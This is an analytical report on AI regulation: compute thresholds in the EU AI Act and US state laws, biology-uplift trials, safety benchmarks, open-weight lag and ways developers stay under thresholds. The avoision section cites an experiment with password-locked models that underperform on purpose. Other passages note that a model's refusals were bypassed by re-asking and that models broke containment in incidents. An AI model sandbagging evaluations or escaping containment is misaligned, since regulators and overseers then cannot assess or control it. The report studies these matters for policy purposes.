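Even a separate compute threshold for biology can't distinguish a model of plant enzymes from a model of human viruses. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA. The standard formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 20 times the threshold. As a precaution, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. Including them would have made the model more useful for causing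 harm but would hardly have changed the operation count.

Cohere also argues, more generally, that a model's risk depends on its training data, where people use it and the safety work behind it, none of which training compute reflects. It contrasts compute thresholds with the birth-weight thresholds used in medicine, where good evidence links the measure directly to harm. Cohere sells language models, so it has an interest in the rules, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest.

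The order's lower threshold also did not cover chatbots, which learn mainly from ordinary text. A chatbot may be trained on a great deal of virology and still fall well below the higher threshold of 10^26 operations.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Written tests suggest that chatbots could seriously help someone trying to make a biological weapon. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reported that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

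*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little laboratory experience. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

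The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants got goals without instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people succeed without language models, that interval corresponds to a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% with them. The result is therefore consistent with a large benefit, a large handicap or no effect.

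The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results favour the group with language models. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis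 because completion rates were low, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered beforehand.

The participants' records suggest why the models' strong test scores did not carry over to practical work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes a beginner may not notice. About 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does.

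The trial does not show that language models are safe in this respect. Its participants used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer. But a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they performed the steps separately.

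The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so safeguards don't explain the result. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by registering their main outcome in advance and having staff judge the samples without knowing which group they came from.

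### Safety benchmarks

A regulator could also test for safety directly, but many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, using the weighted average that best separated the models. It compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with their ranking by capability score. It made the same comparison with training compute for the 21 models with a published or estimated figure.

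| Benchmark (higher scores mean safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
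| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding bias when facts are missing | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |

A developer could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and advertise the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Such a benchmark may still measure something useful, since people benefit from a model that makes fewer false claims. But regulators learn little from the score if they already know how capable the model is.

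Sycophancy was worse in more capable models. Scores on the three bias benchmarks had no reliable correlation with capability in either direction. With 26 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.39 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and none of the bias correlations was.

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama-3 70B. Developers may since have trained their models to be less sycophantic, which would change that correlation. Desai and colleagues (2026) found that BBQ accuracy ranked models much as reasoning tests did, which seems to contradict the result for bias. The studies may differ because they counted different questions. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 with capability for the BBQ questions that contain enough information to answer, which are close to an ordinary reading test.

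In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts on how to apply the AI Act. One of them, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), proposes classifying models by both their general capability and their tendency to cause specific harms. All models would first take cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a minimum level, and those meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take more expensive tests for particular dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

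This would save money, but it conflicts with Vanschoren's own point that a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. His first stage would exempt most weaker models from the detailed safety tests. This matters less the lower the regulator sets the minimum.

Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature and cover only some of the harms in question. Some of his examples also measure capability, such as TruthfulQA, which he lists under harmful manipulation, and METR's time horizon, which he lists under loss of control. A second trigger based on these tests would partly repeat the first.

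### How quickly capabilities spread

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users, block requests and withdraw the model. It loses most of that control if it publishes the model's parameters. Anyone can then copy an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and nobody can recall the copies.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

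The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which range from ones a data analyst could attempt to ones that need more than ten years of cybersecurity experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole computer networks. In one 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

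The open models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks, but AISI got around this just by asking again.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. It could also widen. Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open models will match them as quickly. The estimate covers only cyber capabilities, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

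If the gap stays about this size, a company's safeguards against the use of its model in cyberattacks give defenders a few months to fix weaknesses before a similar capability becomes available without those safeguards. A safety assessment of the closed model at its release therefore covers only part of the risk from its capabilities.

### Reach

The number of people who use a model also affects how much harm it can do. Suppose 50 million people each have ten conversations a month with a model that gives misleading information in one conversation out of 1,000. That makes 500,000 misleading conversations a month. A model that misleads ten times as often but has only 10,000 equally active users would produce 1,000.

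Another Joint Research Centre study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), looks at how to measure a model's reach, which it defines as the number of people who directly interact with the model. It excludes people who only read text or see pictures the model produced, because counting them would include nearly everyone on the internet.

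Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with biases that matter little in one conversation but could shift opinion across a society. A popular model might lean towards one political side, repeat stereotypes in stories or favour American cultural norms. They think reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe but is almost certainly causing harm already. They infer this harm from how widely people use these models, and an effect on public opinion would be much harder to measure.

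Röttger and colleagues propose that every company hosting a model for many users should report how many people send it more than a set number of requests each month. The regulator would add up the reports for each model. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model would report its own users, because the model's supplier might count that company as a single customer. They expect the resulting double counting to be small. They reject download counts and social media mentions, which are easy to manipulate and don't show how many people use a model.

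Annex XIII of the AI Act already mentions reach, presuming that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. Röttger and colleagues mean a much larger number, probably millions of individual users. One of the Act's recitals allows a model to count as a systemic risk because of its reach alone. However, the Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so a company whose model is popular but not especially capable could dispute the classification.

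### Harms that have little to do with size

A model's size is a poor guide to the risk of discrimination. A small model can learn prejudices from its training data, and the harm depends on what people use it for. A biased model that sorts job applications for a large employer can do more damage than a far larger model that writes advertising copy. Ren and colleagues found weak correlations for bias benchmarks, which is consistent with this, although those benchmarks test answers to set questions rather than decisions in real workplaces.

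Sexual deepfakes, fake intimate images of real people, don't require a large model. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, can run on a home computer with a good graphics card. Its developers reported 150,000 hours of training on A100 chips. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that comes to about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a 150th of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Lowering the threshold to include such a model would also bring in many harmless ones. The harm depends much more on whether apps and websites allow people to make such images, how quickly platforms remove them, and whether the law punishes those who share them than on training compute.

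## Compute thresholds in law and how developers can stay under them

Laws that regulate general-purpose AI by training compute mostly set the threshold for stricter duties at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A developer that crosses the threshold has to test, report or publish more, but none of these laws bans larger models. Developers have several lawful ways to stay below the threshold, but there is little evidence that any has done so to avoid the rules. The best-documented response to a compute limit comes from Nvidia, which redesigned its chips to fit US export controls.

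### The rules and their status

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates text, speech, or images or video from text | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Same |
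| EU AI Act, modified models | Another company modifies a model with more than a third of its original training compute | Take on a provider's duties for the modified model | Same |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Report to the federal government, including safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations for over $10 million | Adopt a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, undergo audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
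| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish transparency reports and report critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 and later amended; takes effect in January 2027 |
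| South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, among other conditions | Assess and reduce risks, set up a system for handling safety incidents | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines |

The executive order told the US Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report, and set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had crossed that threshold by the end of 2024, and that the secretary had still not issued a definition. President Trump revoked the order a few weeks later, so its general threshold may never have applied to any model.

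When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether a law should be based on the number and cost of computations or on a system's actual risks. To keep the threshold current as methods improved, a May 2024 draft of the bill would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final bill used fixed numbers instead, which are easier to check but go out of date. SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept the 10^26 threshold and added a test of the developer's revenue.

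### What the two EU thresholds do

Training compute above the lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP is evidence, but not proof, that a model is general-purpose. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, which is too narrow a task for the model to count as general-purpose. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

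The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The provider (the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name) can try to rebut this presumption, for example by using benchmark results to show that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing a systemic risk that still exists.

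The European Commission expects a provider to estimate its total training compute before pre-training starts, because providers have to reserve their chips by then anyway. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly months before the model exists. If it is below, the provider has to keep checking the total through later training.

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still face the stricter duties. Under the Act, any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users. But unless the Commission adds other criteria, a provider has to notify it only when a model crosses a compute threshold. The Commission therefore has to find models below the threshold some other way, such as through an alert from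 its panel of scientific advisers.

### When another company modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. At the speed Meta reported and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $18 million. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today and expects the rule to matter more in future.

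The rule uses a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes proportionally more compute. Under a fixed number, a minor change to a very large model would count the same as a complete overhaul of a small one.

If the modifying company does not know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant EU threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, not knowing the original compute would lower the limit a hundredfold, from 3.3 × 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^24, so companies that modify the largest models have a good reason to ask for the figure.

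A company that exceeds the limit when modifying an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modified one does too, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

The one-third rule applies only to developers independent of the original provider. If the original provider trains its model further, or pays a contractor to do so, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the extra compute to the model's total.

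### How the 10^25 threshold has aged

Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP in December 2024, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported for the legal news service MLex that people expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). At $2 per chip-hour and the speed Meta reported for Llama, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which many companies outside the leading group can afford.

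Bertuzzi also reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The Act allows the Commission to change the number without a new law, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it gives no formula for the adjustment. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly.

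An internal Commission document from February 2026 set out the year's priorities for implementing the Act, including a review of the compute threshold (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). LexisNexis adds that this may not rule out action on them that year.

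The European Commission's *Article 52* summarizes the notification duty in the Act as amended in July 2026, and it still refers to the compute threshold. In November 2026, the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* described the AI Office's first enforcement actions. The office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke containment. The announcement mentions no new threshold and no model designated on grounds other than compute. This is weak evidence that no such designation exists, because the announcement is short and mainly about the panel. Article 52(6) of the Act, quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to keep a public list, and any designated model should appear on it.

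Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as the leading companies use more compute, while one meant to mark a fixed level of danger has to fall, because better methods reach that level with less compute each year. The Commission says that what counts as "high-impact capabilities" will change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. A model that led the field in 2023 could therefore leave the category without becoming any less dangerous.

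### Techniques that need less training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold. They estimate what each one saves and propose a change to the law:

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 15% extra compute gives a detectable gain in general capability | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
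| Reusing an existing model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Cover every model whose teacher was above the threshold, and use a threshold 10 times lower for models trained this way |
| Expanding a smaller trained model | 20% to 76% less training compute | Lower the EU threshold for such models to 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Using more compute per answer | About 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute, with larger trades in mathematics and coding | Convert the extra inference compute into training compute and add it to the total |

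**Fine-tuning** was a gap mainly in the American rules. The executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards 10^26 operations, and SB 1047 counted it only if the original model was above that threshold. A developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold and called the rest of the training fine-tuning. The AI Act and SB 53 both include fine-tuning in the total.

Pistillo and Villalobos don't want regulators to count all fine-tuning. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. They look instead for the smallest amount that reliably improves general capability. From the data of Hoffmann and colleagues, they estimate that loss varies by about 1% between similar runs, so a drop of 2% is probably a real improvement. If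 loss falls with compute to the power of 0.15, the required increase is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

This calculation underestimates the compute needed to lower the loss. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the part of the loss above a minimum that no model can get below. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.94, of which only 0.25 is above that minimum. Lowering its total loss by 2% would take well over twice its original compute, so the formula gives little support for a limit of 15%.

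Loss also poorly predicts what targeted training can achieve. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 used less than 10% of the base model's pre-training compute. If another company had done that training, it would have stayed below both the 15% limit and the EU's one-third limit.

**Reusing a model** covers distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained system guides a new one, which can surpass it. In reincarnation, developers use an earlier system to shorten the training of its successor. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a kickstarted system that needed about a tenth of the steps to match one trained from scratch. For reincarnation, they report savings of 10 to 15 times when matching the earlier system, but only 2 to 5 times when surpassing it.

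Tenfold is probably too high as a general estimate of how much distillation reduces the compute needed for language models. Some of the evidence for it concerns student models up to 10 times smaller than their teachers, but a smaller student does not necessarily perform as well as its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce a direct comparison of language models in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

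A developer could also train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the smaller student model. The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. But it says a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes essential to a product it sells. Producing training data for a commercial model might qualify, in which case the developer would have duties for the unreleased teacher as well. The EU's Court of Justice would have the final say on that interpretation.

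Covering every model distilled from a large teacher model would close this gap more directly. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, included a similar rule for models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Such a rule works best when the developer knows the teacher's compute, which it often doesn't if it buys the outputs from another company.

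**Model expansion** means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then continuing its training. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained. The Commission counts the compute used to train the reused parameters, so a developer can't leave out the first stage, but the method still reduces total compute. The 76% saving at the top of the estimated range comes from an image-recognition model. The same method saved 39% on the language model BERT-Base and 60% on a small GPT model. All three are very small by current standards, so the saving near 10^25 FLOP could be quite different.

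**Inference compute** does not count towards any of these thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that normally uses about 10^11 FLOP at inference. If the developer raised inference compute to 10^15 FLOP, Pistillo and Villalobos would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. They describe the increase as three orders of magnitude, although it is four. They estimate that, outside mathematics and coding, the gains from more inference compute level off after two or three orders of magnitude.

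They doubt that many developers would use inference to get around a threshold, because every answer would cost far more. Reasoning models have since made long, expensive answers common, so a developer may end up with a strong model below the threshold without trying to avoid it. A rule that converted inference compute into training compute would also be hard to enforce, because customers often choose how long a model reasons, and the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

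Hiding a teacher model is more clearly a loophole than expanding a smaller model, because it conceals compute that helped produce the final model. Expanding a smaller model reduces the compute used, as a better training algorithm would. If regulators lowered the threshold for each efficient technique, the rule would gradually come to be based on estimated capability rather than compute. Regulators would have to agree on how much compute each technique saves and revise those figures as methods improved.

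### Splitting the work between companies

Under the Commission's guidelines, dividing a training run between partners does not lower the compute total, because the partners still produce one model. If a consortium has a model developed, its coordinator is usually the provider. A contractor's work counts as the provider's own.

Two independent companies, working one after the other, could produce a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP without either exceeding a threshold that applies to it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes its parameters, and another trains it further with 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The first company stays below 10^25 FLOP. The second uses just under a third of the original compute, so by that measure it does not become a provider. The resulting model has been trained with a total of 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP.

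The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third rule is only indicative. It considers whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or risk, and whether the second company was really acting for the first. Who controls the parameters may be important evidence on the second question. The same result would break the rules if the two companies had secretly agreed on it, but not if they had produced it independently.

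### Avoision

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They include only behaviour that follows the letter of the AI Act, runs against its purpose and makes economic sense for the company. They sort it into three tiers, according to which part of the Act the company is trying to exploit:

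| Tier | Aim | Example under the AI Act | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Escape the law altogether | Have a person outside the EU read a system's output and pass on a decision, then argue that the output was never used in the EU | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals because EU rules covered only genetic modification |
| Exemptions | Qualify for an exception | Present commercial work as scientific research, or publish a model under an "open" licence that lets others do little with it | Japan killed about 330 whales a year for "research" under an exception to whaling rules |
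| Categories | Fall into a class with lighter duties | Keep a model from being classed as a systemic risk | Chrysler designed a car that US environmental rules treated as a light truck |

Compute thresholds belong to the third tier. Yew and colleagues call attempts to stay below them "FLOP-gaming", and discuss small but capable models, distillation and decentralised training as possible methods. Decentralised training spreads a run over many devices in different places, which makes the total compute hard to measure and could give a developer a plausible excuse for not knowing it had crossed the threshold.

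Replacing compute with another measure would not remove developers' incentive to stay under the threshold. If regulators relied on benchmarks, developers could choose those on which their models looked weak, which Yew and colleagues call benchmark shopping, or deliberately train a model to underperform. In one experiment that Yew and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned models so that a password in the prompt controlled how well they scored. Volkswagen similarly installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during tests.

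Developers have a real incentive to stay under the threshold, but its financial value is hard to estimate. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add as much as 17% to development costs. These are general figures for the Act, and duties for models with systemic risk may cost more. Open-source developers have an additional reason to stay below 10^25 FLOP, because models with systemic risk lose the Act's open-source exemptions. Lawful avoidance is also more attractive than ignoring the duties, because providers that break the rules for general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

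### Little evidence of actual avoidance

Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025 that little avoision of the AI Act had been documented so far, which is why they relied heavily on precedents from other fields. Neither they nor Pistillo and Villalobos identify a developer that admitted to keeping a model below 10^25 FLOP to avoid the Act, and neither paper reports a cluster of models just below the threshold.

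The growing number of models above 10^25 FLOP suggests that the leading companies have not limited their training compute to stay under the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is one of the best-known capable models below it, but DeepSeek had other reasons to limit compute. It trained the model on about 2,000 chips, and US export controls limited its access to better ones.

Outsiders would find it hard to detect a modest amount of threshold avoidance. Most developers don't publish their training compute, and estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP might appear in a public database at between 4.5 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25, so a cluster of models just below the threshold would be harder to see. Even a visible cluster would not prove intent, because developers with similar budgets may buy similar amounts of computing. Internal planning documents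 would be stronger evidence, as would a training run that stopped early for no technical or financial reason.

Regulators know more than the public, but they depend on what developers tell them. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical check on reported training compute. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with about 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but owners can access those counters through the chip's firmware, so the counts are not secure evidence. Tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become common enough to be useful. For now, a developer that under-reported its training compute would be breaking the law but might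 not be caught.

### Nvidia's chips for China

Evidence of companies designing to a limit is much clearer in the chip industry. In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China. A chip needed a licence if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and links that ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

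By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 at AI calculations but had links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said the chip met the government's test. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, slowing the links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

Slower links make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s. Its engineers reduced the traffic, partly by limiting each token to experts on at most four machines.

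In October 2023, the bureau dropped the condition on link speed, so the A800, which scored 4,992, and the H800, which scored about 15,800, both needed licences. The bureau also introduced a limit on performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip, so that companies could not get around the rule by combining many small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a second tier of restrictions started. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed is valuable for running finished models, but the rule did not measure it. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to export the H20 to China, but allowed sales again later that year.

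Nvidia's motive is clear because it said what the A800 was for. But a chip maker has a much stronger incentive to stay under a threshold than a model developer does. Nvidia risked losing a large market altogether if its chips exceeded the export limit, whereas a developer above 10^25 FLOP can still sell its model in the EU if it does the required safety work. A chip's speed is also a published specification that customers can check, so Nvidia could hardly have concealed what it was doing. The chips show that companies will design a product to stay under a threshold when they couldn't sell it otherwise, but they are weaker evidence of how companies respond when a threshold only affects how much testing and paperwork they face.

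### What staying below costs in capability

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a developer who cuts training compute usually ends up with a weaker model. If so, avoiding the rule also reduces the danger it is meant to address. The strength of this reply depends on how much compute the developer has to cut.

The results of Mertens and colleagues suggest roughly how much performance a developer would lose by staying under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Cutting a model's planned compute from 10^26 FLOP to just under 10^25 might lower its MMLU-Pro score from about 69% to 50%. Cutting it from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 would lower the score by less than 2 percentage points, which customers might not notice. Compute made less difference among the larger models from major developers, where the tenfold cut would lower a score of 69% only to about 58%.

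The companies at the frontier therefore have little reason to stay below 10^25 FLOP. They compete on capability, and cutting compute that far would hurt them much more than the legal duties do. Companies whose planned models are only slightly above the threshold are the most tempted to get under it. Such models are usually well behind the leaders, and their providers could instead try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk openly.

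The techniques that make up for less training compute also have limits. Distillation needs a strong teacher model, so somebody usually has to train a larger model first, and if that model is on the EU market, its provider has legal duties for it. Extra inference compute makes every answer more expensive. Expanding a smaller model might save half the compute, which could bring a planned total of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP below the EU threshold of 10^25 but would leave a planned total of 10^26 above it.

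The reply is weakest for a developer that starts with someone else's capable model and wants to improve one ability, such as cybersecurity. This developer may not care about general performance, and reasoning training can greatly improve a model using a small share of its original compute. The developer can therefore stay well below the one-third limit and still produce a model that is much better at a dangerous task.

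## Choosing a measure for a given decision

Training compute is the best available measure for deciding which developers must report to a regulator before they train a model, because developers can estimate it in advance. It is a poor measure for deciding whether a finished model is safe to release, since the company can test the model directly by then.

### Six criteria

Heim and Koessler compare possible measures for regulation on six features:

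1. The measure tracks risk, so higher values go with greater danger.
2. It is easy to measure, so companies can tell cheaply whether a rule applies to them.
3. It is hard to circumvent, because a developer can't lower the number without also making the model less capable.
4. Developers know it before they deploy the model, and preferably before they train it.
5. Outsiders can verify it without seeing trade secrets.
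6. It tracks cost, so the duties fall on organisations that can afford them.

The sixth feature is about fairness to small companies rather than danger, so a measure can do well on it and still miss a dangerous model from a small laboratory.

The measures that track risk most closely tend to be the hardest to obtain. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest using crude measures to trigger light, provisional duties, and keeping burdensome or final ones for measures that track risk better. Other regulators already use simple thresholds to decide what needs a closer look, without treating them as proof of harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

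### How seven measures compare

Heim and Koessler published first-pass ratings of eleven measures in 2024. The table shows their ratings for four of these measures. Rows with an asterisk are additions based on rougher judgement.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to circumvent | Known in advance | Verifiable from outside | Tracks cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Before training | High | High |
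| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Before training | High | Medium to high |
| Benchmark scores* | Medium | Medium to high | Low | After training, before release | Medium | Medium to high |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | After training, before release | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | Sometimes before release | Medium | Medium |
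| Spending on training* | Low to medium | Low to medium | Medium | Before training, roughly | Medium | High |
| Company revenue* | Low | High | Medium | Before training | High | Medium |

Spending is a worse measure than compute because it gives much the same information with more uncertainty. Erben and colleagues point out that a cost threshold is based on the price of the same operations, and that nobody has settled whether to include staff and experiments. Computing also gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.35 a year in the estimate they cite, so $7 million would buy about two and a half times as many operations after three years. Revenue is easier to check, because accountants already check it, but it depends more on a company's sales than on what its models can do.

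Two of the ratings for compute now look generous. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in any general-purpose model they knew of. Reasoning training has since produced large gains from a modest amount of extra compute, so a developer can now lower the count by doing less pre-training, with less loss of capability. A rating of "medium" for resistance to circumvention would be fairer. The disputes over synthetic data and teacher models also make compute harder to measure than Heim and Koessler expected.

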